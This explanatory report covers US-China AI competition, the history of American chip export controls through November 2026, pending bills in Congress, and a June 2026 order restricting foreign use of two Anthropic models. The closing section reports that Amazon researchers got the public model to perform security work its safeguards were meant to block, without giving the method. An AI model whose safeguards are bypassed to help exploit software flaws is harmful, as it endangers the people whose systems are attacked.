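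Rendall and colleagues take the loosening of American chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently tried to race, which implies that strict controls would look like racing. They probably would look that way to Beijing, because Chinese officials can see the controls but not what the United States intends to do with its lead. The reply becomes much more convincing if American companies slow down visibly, under rules that outsiders can check.

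### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, thinks the AI race is mostly an American idea. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that American companies are racing to AGI and that China has longer-term development goals. Babic and Wong, two scholars at the University of Hong Kong, also reject the "race" label in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026).

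Chinese plans offer some support for the view that the state is not making a serious effort to build AGI. Transformer reports that the "AI+" initiative, the most comprehensive blueprint for China's AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China commits only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

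Planned spending supports the same conclusion. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

This evidence doesn't show what China would do if it could get more chips. Brookings attributes the constraints on Chinese labs partly to American export controls, so low spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build AGI, and published plans would not reveal a secret programme. The evidence does count against confident claims that Beijing is already in an all-out race, a common assumption in American policy debate.

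Talk of a race could also help to start one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

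### Who gains from the fear of China?

The idea of an arms race brings American AI companies the patronage of their government, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry. Transformer's article gives the most detailed evidence for this. It draws on *When the chips are down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, and relies mostly on public documents:

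- **Testimony.** In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as face recognition would put the country behind Chinese competitors.
- **Advertising.** After Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022.
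- **A campaign against a state law.** A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead.
- **Comments to the government.** OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.
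- **Election spending.** A political fund started by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million to back "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that it says would help China.

The article also cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a vast AGI project and OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

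Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses some of the same material for a narrower argument. It covers OpenAI's and Google's comments on the AI Action Plan, a 2025 Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", and a proposal in Congress to bar US states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China.

Abiri calls the underlying idea, giving up safety rules to stay ahead, the "Regulation Sacrifice." It makes sense only if the lead lasts, which Abiri doubts. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, according to a 2025 index. Cutting safety rules for a few months' advantage would then not be worthwhile. The same figures are a problem for supporters of chip controls, whose case also depends on a lasting lead.

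These documents are good evidence that companies used fear of China to ask for things they wanted anyway, but much weaker evidence that the tactic worked. Congress did not enact the ten-year ban on state laws, and most American voters told pollsters they wanted strict rules even if that meant losing the lead. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but that alone doesn't show that he did so because of the argument about China.

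A claim can also be true even if the person making it profits from it. American officials appear to have believed this one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes *Axios* reporters who wrote that every background conversation they had with President Biden's senior staff came back to China. That suggests the fear was more than a public slogan, although officials who speak on background choose what to tell reporters.

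Companies also profit from opposite positions. Anthropic stresses the danger from China while asking for more regulation, and its competitors use the same danger to argue for less. Nvidia gains when people worry less about who gets its chips. Woodhouse recalls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that it did not really matter which country got there first. But in December 2026 Huang told Congress that America must win.

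Transformer discloses its own interests. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and, under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, funded research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on chip controls. Knowing who funds an argument helps readers decide which facts to check, but it cannot show whether a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

### Misuse by democracies

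Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most worrying group, after the Chinese Communist Party. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States. If so, a policy that concentrates the technology in one country shifts the danger to that country instead of removing it.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made this worry more concrete. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Two courts have since ruled on the matter in opposite directions, under different laws:

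- In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by 2 to 1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

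The government's refusal shows that an elected government can reject limits on AI that a company considers basic and penalise the company for insisting on them. It does not prove that the government planned mass surveillance, since a military customer may object to any supplier setting conditions.

The Anthropic case also offers the best reply to the argument against singling out states. Anthropic refused publicly, sued the government and won in one court, and newspapers reported every stage. A Chinese AI company could hardly do the same to the People's Liberation Army. The two countries differ in how many people can object and whether anyone can stop the government.

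That difference is real, but the September ruling suggests that courts may defer to a government that invokes national security. This is a strong reason for legal limits on AI use by democracies, which Amodei also supports, but it is not a reason to let autocracies have the chips.

### The view from China

China's government calls the chip controls economic coercion. It says the United States stretches "national security" to cover ordinary trade so that it can hold back a competitor. The rivalry does extend beyond weapons. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) notes that controls now cover capital and personnel as well as advanced chips.

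Coercion usually means threatening harm to make somebody do something. A permanent ban on selling the best chips doesn't fit that definition well, because the US demands nothing and only denies China a capability. The charge of coercion became more plausible once Washington began to treat the controls as something to trade. Under the terms for the H200, the US government collects 25% of the value of each shipment, which does not reduce any danger the chips pose in China's hands.

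The usual reply is that every major power restricts technology with military uses. China does too, and has used export licences for rare earth minerals to pressure other countries. This answers the complaint that the United States is behaving unusually, but not the complaint that the controls also slow Chinese medicine, science and ordinary business.

Chinese scholars have criticised the reasoning behind the controls in more detail. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue that the proposals in Amodei's June essay closely match Anthropic's commercial interests. They say compulsory safety tests would cost Anthropic little, because it already runs many itself, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. A reputation for safety might also help the company sell its shares to investors.

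They also object that Amodei's coalition of democracies ties technical standards to ideology. They note that the essay proposes banning fully autonomous weapons only for use inside the United States, and argue that a policy truly meant to protect human safety would apply the ban everywhere.

The objection about testing is weaker than it looks, because Amodei would require tests only for models above a threshold of computing power that few universities or start-ups would reach. The objection about weapons is harder to dismiss, because a machine that chooses whom to kill is no safer for a foreigner than for an American. Amodei answers that democracies need strong AI to defend themselves against autocracies, but this will not persuade people who regard the United States as the more likely aggressor.

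Yao and Guo also write that the day after the essay appeared, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its newest models, and that the company had to switch them off for all customers. They conclude that a company that ties itself to national strategy can be harmed by that strategy. They do not discuss China's own use of AI for surveillance. Scholars at a Chinese state university would have found that hard to criticise, so the omission is weak evidence of what they think.

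### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can measure whether restrictions speed up Huawei's production, and better intelligence could show whether China has a serious AGI programme. Nobody can observe whether an American government would use a lead to make AI safer until that lead exists. The most important factual question is how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, and it is also the one with the least evidence.

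Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. One is whether repression alone justifies withholding a technology that could also improve people's lives. Another is how far a country may slow a rival's whole economy to weaken its army. People also disagree about whether an elected government that has refused to accept limits deserves more trust with a dangerous technology.

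The hardest choice of this kind is between two disasters. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant nuclear war was better than Communist rule. Suppose two officials agree that racing carries a 10% risk of losing control of AI and holding back carries a 30% risk of Chinese domination. One might race because domination is more likely, while the other might hold back because a country can recover from domination but not from extinction.

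## How did these fears become limits on chip sales?

Most of the limits began as regulations, which the Commerce Department can issue without a vote in Congress. The Biden administration stopped sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, mainly because it feared what China's army would do with them. The Trump administration later approved some sales and treated the limits as something to bargain with. It tightened them again in November 2026, during a scandal at Nvidia.

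The official reasons for the limits also changed. They included concern about repression until January 2025, but this concern does not appear in the announcements of the two main rules issued in 2026.

| Date | Decision | Official reason | What the reason names |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, revised October 2023 | Restrict advanced chips and chipmaking machines for China | China would use them to modernise its army and violate human rights | Military use, repression |
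| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: require licences for advanced chips worldwide | Chips could reach hostile states and serve cyberattacks or human rights violations | Military use, repression |
| April 2025 | Stop sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | The chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers | Military use, by implication |
| May 2025 | Shelve the Diffusion Rule | It would burden American companies and offend friendly countries | Commercial and diplomatic interests |
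| July 2025 | Allow H20 sales again | Chinese AI should run on American chips | Commercial rivalry |
| December 2025 | Allow sales of the stronger H200 | Sales would strengthen American technology and national security | Mostly commercial rivalry |
| November 2026 | Restrict remote access to chips | Renting chips abroad gets around the existing limits | National security in general |

### The first limits, 2022 and 2023

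The October 2022 rules covered both the chips China could buy and the machines it would need to make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later described the rules' target as chips "critical for military advantage". BIS also said in 2022 that China used such technology to commit human rights abuses.

A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both of two thresholds, one for computing performance and one for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Exchange speed matters because thousands of chips have to work together to train a large model. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and the H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections.

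In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection threshold with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slowly it exchanged data. The H800 was far above that. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400.

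BIS issued separate rules for chips and for chipmaking equipment that month. The chip rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), refers to China's military modernisation. The equipment rule, Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), adds the aim of "degrading its ability to violate human rights". Military use was evidently the main concern, since police cameras can recognise faces with much weaker chips.

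### Dutch and Japanese controls

China could still have bought chipmaking machines from Dutch and Japanese firms. The Dutch government had kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019, under American pressure. In July 2023 Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment, and in September the Netherlands began to require them for some of ASML's older machines. Neither government named China as the target.

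In October 2023, a US rule covered more of the chipmaking machines that the Netherlands and Japan restricted, apparently to match their controls, according to Mondaq. A December 2024 rule added high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data, and extended US control to more equipment made abroad, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

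These controls still leave a large legal trade. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

### A worldwide system that never started

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to the rationing that the Allied Powers used in the First World War. It divided the world into three groups:

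- **Allies and partners.** Companies could send chips without a licence to 18 countries and territories, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, under an exception described in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).
- **Arms-embargoed countries.** China, Russia, Iran and the rest of Country Group D:5 could not expect to get any.
- **Everyone else.** Countries such as India, Israel and Poland each got a quota.

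The quota was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) per country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That is equal to 50,000 H100 chips at 15,800 TPP each. A country could double its quota by making an agreement with the United States.

Chip sales to Poland, a NATO ally, raised concern because the chips might be sent on to other countries. Hardly anyone thought Poland itself would misuse AI. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) describes the aim as keeping large groups of chips in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse. Fear of a few states thus led to limits on chip sales to most of the world, including many democracies.

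Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Some countries had complained that they were being shut out, and Nvidia and other chipmakers had lobbied against the restrictions, according to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. Some members of Congress also feared that countries without American chips would buy Chinese ones.

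Shelving the rule may have accidentally opened a gap, because some exporters apparently took the announcement to mean that they could sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later, an unsigned paper circulated in Washington, warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department published new guidance two days after the date on the paper. In the guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied.

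### Selling to China again

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, sees this as a break with the long-standing American position that national security controls are not negotiable. China's government then told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and hold out for a better offer.

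On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, more than six times the H20's. The US government would take 25% of the sales revenue.

BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 with a rule for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) adds that the chips must already have been on sale in the United States. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. An exporter who wants a licence has to meet several conditions:

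- The sale must not leave American customers short of chips.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what customers in the United States receive, under the text in the Federal Register (2026).
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, to keep unauthorised users from getting remote access.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

Testing also gives the government a way to collect its share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but customs can charge an import tariff when chips made in Taiwan arrive for testing. Khawam notes that critics question whether that is legal.

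The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) says that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The conditions on those sales were the main remaining sign of fear of China's army, and critics doubt that they can work. Khawam cites two analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who point out that chips can change hands once they are in China and that the most likely buyers have links to the army. The US Defense Department classes one of those buyers, Tencent, as a "Chinese Military Company".

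A limit of half of American sales is also high. According to Khawam, it would let China buy nearly 900,000 chips as powerful as the H200, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The Commerce Department approved almost that many. *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), from the tabloid RadarOnline, reports that records released by Brian Mast list approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. It also notes that approval does not mean the chips were delivered. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China, according to Eastland.

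Relations with China also affected the rule on affiliates of Entity List companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it in November 2025, soon after Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on a trade truce. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to a summary of official notices on the page of PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025).

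### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company and a major Nvidia customer, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. American officials suspect it of also sending advanced Nvidia chips on to China. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws.

The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department described in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. That same month, American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who was an executive there. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal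 investigation.

All this became a political crisis on 29 October 2026. *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset and had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who is not a relative. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give a timeline of what followed:

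- **8 November:** Jensen Huang admitted to an affair in a message to employees. Nvidia's board opened an investigation into whether a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him.
- **12 November:** Huang resigned.
- **23 November:** The board reinstated him after President Trump had lobbied it directly.

The spying allegation remains unproven. The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* reports that China's government denies it and that Huang's message named nobody. Business Today's *'Correct and proper decision'* says officials have not concluded that Alice Huang engaged in espionage. This is compatible with the *Times* report, because an intelligence agency can regard someone as a source without having enough evidence for a criminal case.

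Nvidia said early in its inquiry that it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised its secrets or national security. According to Trump, who had just campaigned for Jensen Huang's return, the attorney general told him that officials had nothing to show that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). But several congressional investigations continue, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

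Hours after the reinstatement, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Alibaba owns one of the companies, Apex, which obtains computing capacity for it in Southeast Asia. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*.

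Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for BIS's delay, saying that Commerce "had the pen". Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and later backed him. If Trump's explanation is right, concern for relations with China delayed action against a company that Nvidia itself had stopped supplying 17 months earlier.

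### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned and on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

The rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. ETV Bharat incorrectly reported that it took effect immediately.

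The limit for companies from D:5 countries or Macau is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, and it applies to data centres anywhere in the world. If a data centre in Japan rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company, the total is 7.9 million TPP and the rental needs no licence. Renting 800 brings the total to 12.6 million, which does need one. Splitting the 800 chips equally between two buildings doesn't avoid the requirement if the buildings share their work, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

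Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the new threshold also covers much smaller projects. Under the Diffusion Rule, each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The two limits measure different things, but WilmerHale expects more companies to reach the new threshold.

The supplier has to ask the data centre whether people or companies from D:5 countries or Macau own or control any of the data centre's customers, even indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The checks also have to cover more than the direct customer. Holland & Knight explain that a Singaporean firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company counts as giving that company access.

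These checks could be difficult. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, uses Megaspeed as an example of opaque corporate ownership.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, which Legal 500 takes to mean that it is open to granting them. How much the rule restricts Chinese companies will therefore depend on BIS's licensing decisions.

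Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, regardless of the buyer or the size of the order. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and it may add others. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

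**Exemptions.** Buyers headquartered in the United States need no licence in the five countries, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American-run data centres are still subject to the 12 million TPP limit on serving Chinese companies. The limit exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social media, but not systems that generate new content.

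The new rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its country quotas. This changes little in practice, because BIS had never enforced it. But the Trump administration again requires licences for chip exports to countries it does not regard as adversaries, because it fears that the chips will be sent on from there.

BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. The agency had urged Congress to pass a bill to let it control remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale thinks the agency's authority for parts of the rule is unclear, so a data-centre company might challenge those parts in court.

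### The bills in Congress

Regulations can change as quickly as an administration's mind, which is one reason why members of both parties want to put limits into law. They have proposed five main bills:

| Bill | What it would do | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China and other countries of concern | Passed the Senate in 2025; dropped from that year's final defence bill |
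| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips to China and other adversaries; let Congress review sales of weaker ones | Cleared for the new defence bill; not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported chips, so that officials can tell which country they are in | Cleared for the new defence bill; not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment | Cleared for the new defence bill; not yet law |
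| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled chips | Passed the House in January 2026; not yet law |

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so measures attached to it have a good chance of becoming law. According to Eastland, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate banking committee, gave the last approval that the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts needed to go into the final text on 3 December 2026. Both houses still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign it. The White House could also lobby for changes, as it did in 2025, when it and Nvidia got the GAIN AI Act removed.

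Part of the GAIN AI Act survived anyway in the January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to show that American customers will not face a shortage. Huang also told senators in December that the best chips should go to American companies first. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the bill, replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would change the most. Khawam describes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed by 42 votes to 2 in January, and Eastland reports that the bills have changed little since. That version treats chips in two ways:

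- For chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a sale. Congress could then block the sale by a joint resolution.
- For more powerful chips, such as Blackwell, the department would have to refuse every licence. The same would apply to some weaker chips first sold after 1 January 2026, so that Nvidia could not design another H20 to fit just under the limit.

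The ban would matter more than the review. Congress took the review procedure from the law on arms sales. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions under that law but have never blocked a sale, because a president can veto the resolutions. The committee's version would also cancel existing licences, including those issued under the January rule.

The other two measures in the defence bill have drawn different objections. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2026), opposes the Chip Security Act because it would require "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" technology inside chips. The MATCH Act could cost ASML some of its Chinese sales and would put pressure on governments that already have their own controls. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wants all three measures left out of the bill to protect the American chip industry (Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress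 Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). In July, China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority, according to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but the act is not part of this package. It would settle most of the doubt about the legal basis of the November rule. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the act could cover the rental of computing power itself.

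### How much did public opinion matter?

Public opinion does not explain Trump's decision to approve H200 sales to China. In May 2026, 7 in 10 Americans told pollsters they would prohibit sales of sensitive technology to China, and there is no sign that most felt differently when he made the decision five months earlier.

A president can ignore such a majority fairly safely. Approving the chip sales required no vote in Congress, and many people seem to have had no firm view on them before being polled. Opposition also weakens when the United States gets something in return, and the administration presented the sales as a deal that would bring in money and help American companies.

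People with a direct interest in the sales paid closer attention. Days before the House committee voted on the AI OVERWATCH Act, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked it in very similar posts, two of which contained the same typo. Mast accused Nvidia of paying for the campaign. Khawam reports that nobody has identified who paid for it and that Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. American Compass and FDD endorsed the bill, and Anthropic has supported tighter controls.

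Congress has been closer to public opinion than the president has. Members of either party have little to fear from voters if they vote for tighter limits, which may help explain the 42–2 vote. Members also had other reasons, such as wanting more say over the president's decisions.

The November rule came 13 days after midterm elections in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. The poll is weak evidence that voters wanted stricter chip controls, because the question also covered data centres, which are a local issue in much of the country.

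The Nvidia scandal is a more likely reason for the timing. It led one cabinet secretary to blame another on television and made the gaps in the controls embarrassing for the whole administration. But it cannot have been the only cause, because National Law Review calls the rule "long-awaited", and senators had put the three bills into their version of the defence bill by July, more than three months before the scandal broke.

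## Can access to the AI models themselves be restricted?

The US government can make an American company switch off a model within hours, but neither the government nor the companies can yet reliably block some people from using a model while keeping it available to others. The clearest test came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

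### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Within days, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials on 11 June (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut*).

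Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic the next day. Foreign nationals anywhere in the world now needed a government licence to use either model, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. American citizens and permanent residents were exempt, but most people in the United States on work visas, including some Anthropic staff, were not.

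Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its business customers would have had trouble checking it too. For example, if an American bank used a programming tool that automatically sent difficult questions to Fable 5, an engineer in Toronto or an Indian citizen on a work visa in Chicago could use the model without opening an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace all such indirect connections.

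### When is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something. The Commerce Department often sends these letters to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out its two legal grounds:

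- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The military intelligence regulation reflects the fear behind the order, but it names particular countries, while the order covered Canadians and Britons as well. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter also did not explain what a foreign intelligence service would use the models for.

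The order was the first export control to cover a model as such and the first to treat the use of a model as an export. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, had covered model weights. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but the weights stay on the servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on another company's servers was not an export. Congress has still not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over remote access.

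Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might try to control:

| What the government controls | Who is affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who work with them | Does nothing about ordinary users, and may shut out researchers who could fix the safeguards |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for them | Depends on filters that catch such requests |
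| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Using a model may not legally be an export |

The order took the broadest of these approaches. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal framework plausible but doubts it covers all use.

Distillation may be the government's best argument for treating use of a model as an export. If a rival can collect enough answers to train a similar model, each answer gives away a little of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that people can hardly read. An expert can sometimes work backwards from the object code to the source, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated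 differently.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

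### Was the order justified?

Officials described the order as a last resort. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said the administration had first asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a threat to national security. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute. Kessler would not tell Congress whether Jassy had called.

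The government's case depends only partly on how much harm this bypass could do. If Amazon's researchers could get past the safeguards within days, a foreign intelligence service might find a more serious weakness and keep it secret. Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method. They have published no evidence for this, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it with the company.

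Critics answer that the bypass gave nobody a new ability. Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the order denied China only what it already had in this case. Anthropic had a commercial interest in selling its product again, but others agreed with it. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Defenders also use such models to find and repair flaws, so taking away a good one can leave their systems less safe.

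Some critics suspected the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Sacks denied any connection, though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened that denial by celebrating the order online. Revenge became a less convincing explanation two weeks after the order, when OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. The government was evidently worried about other companies' models too, although it had given Anthropic an order rather than a request.

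### Allies and trusted partners

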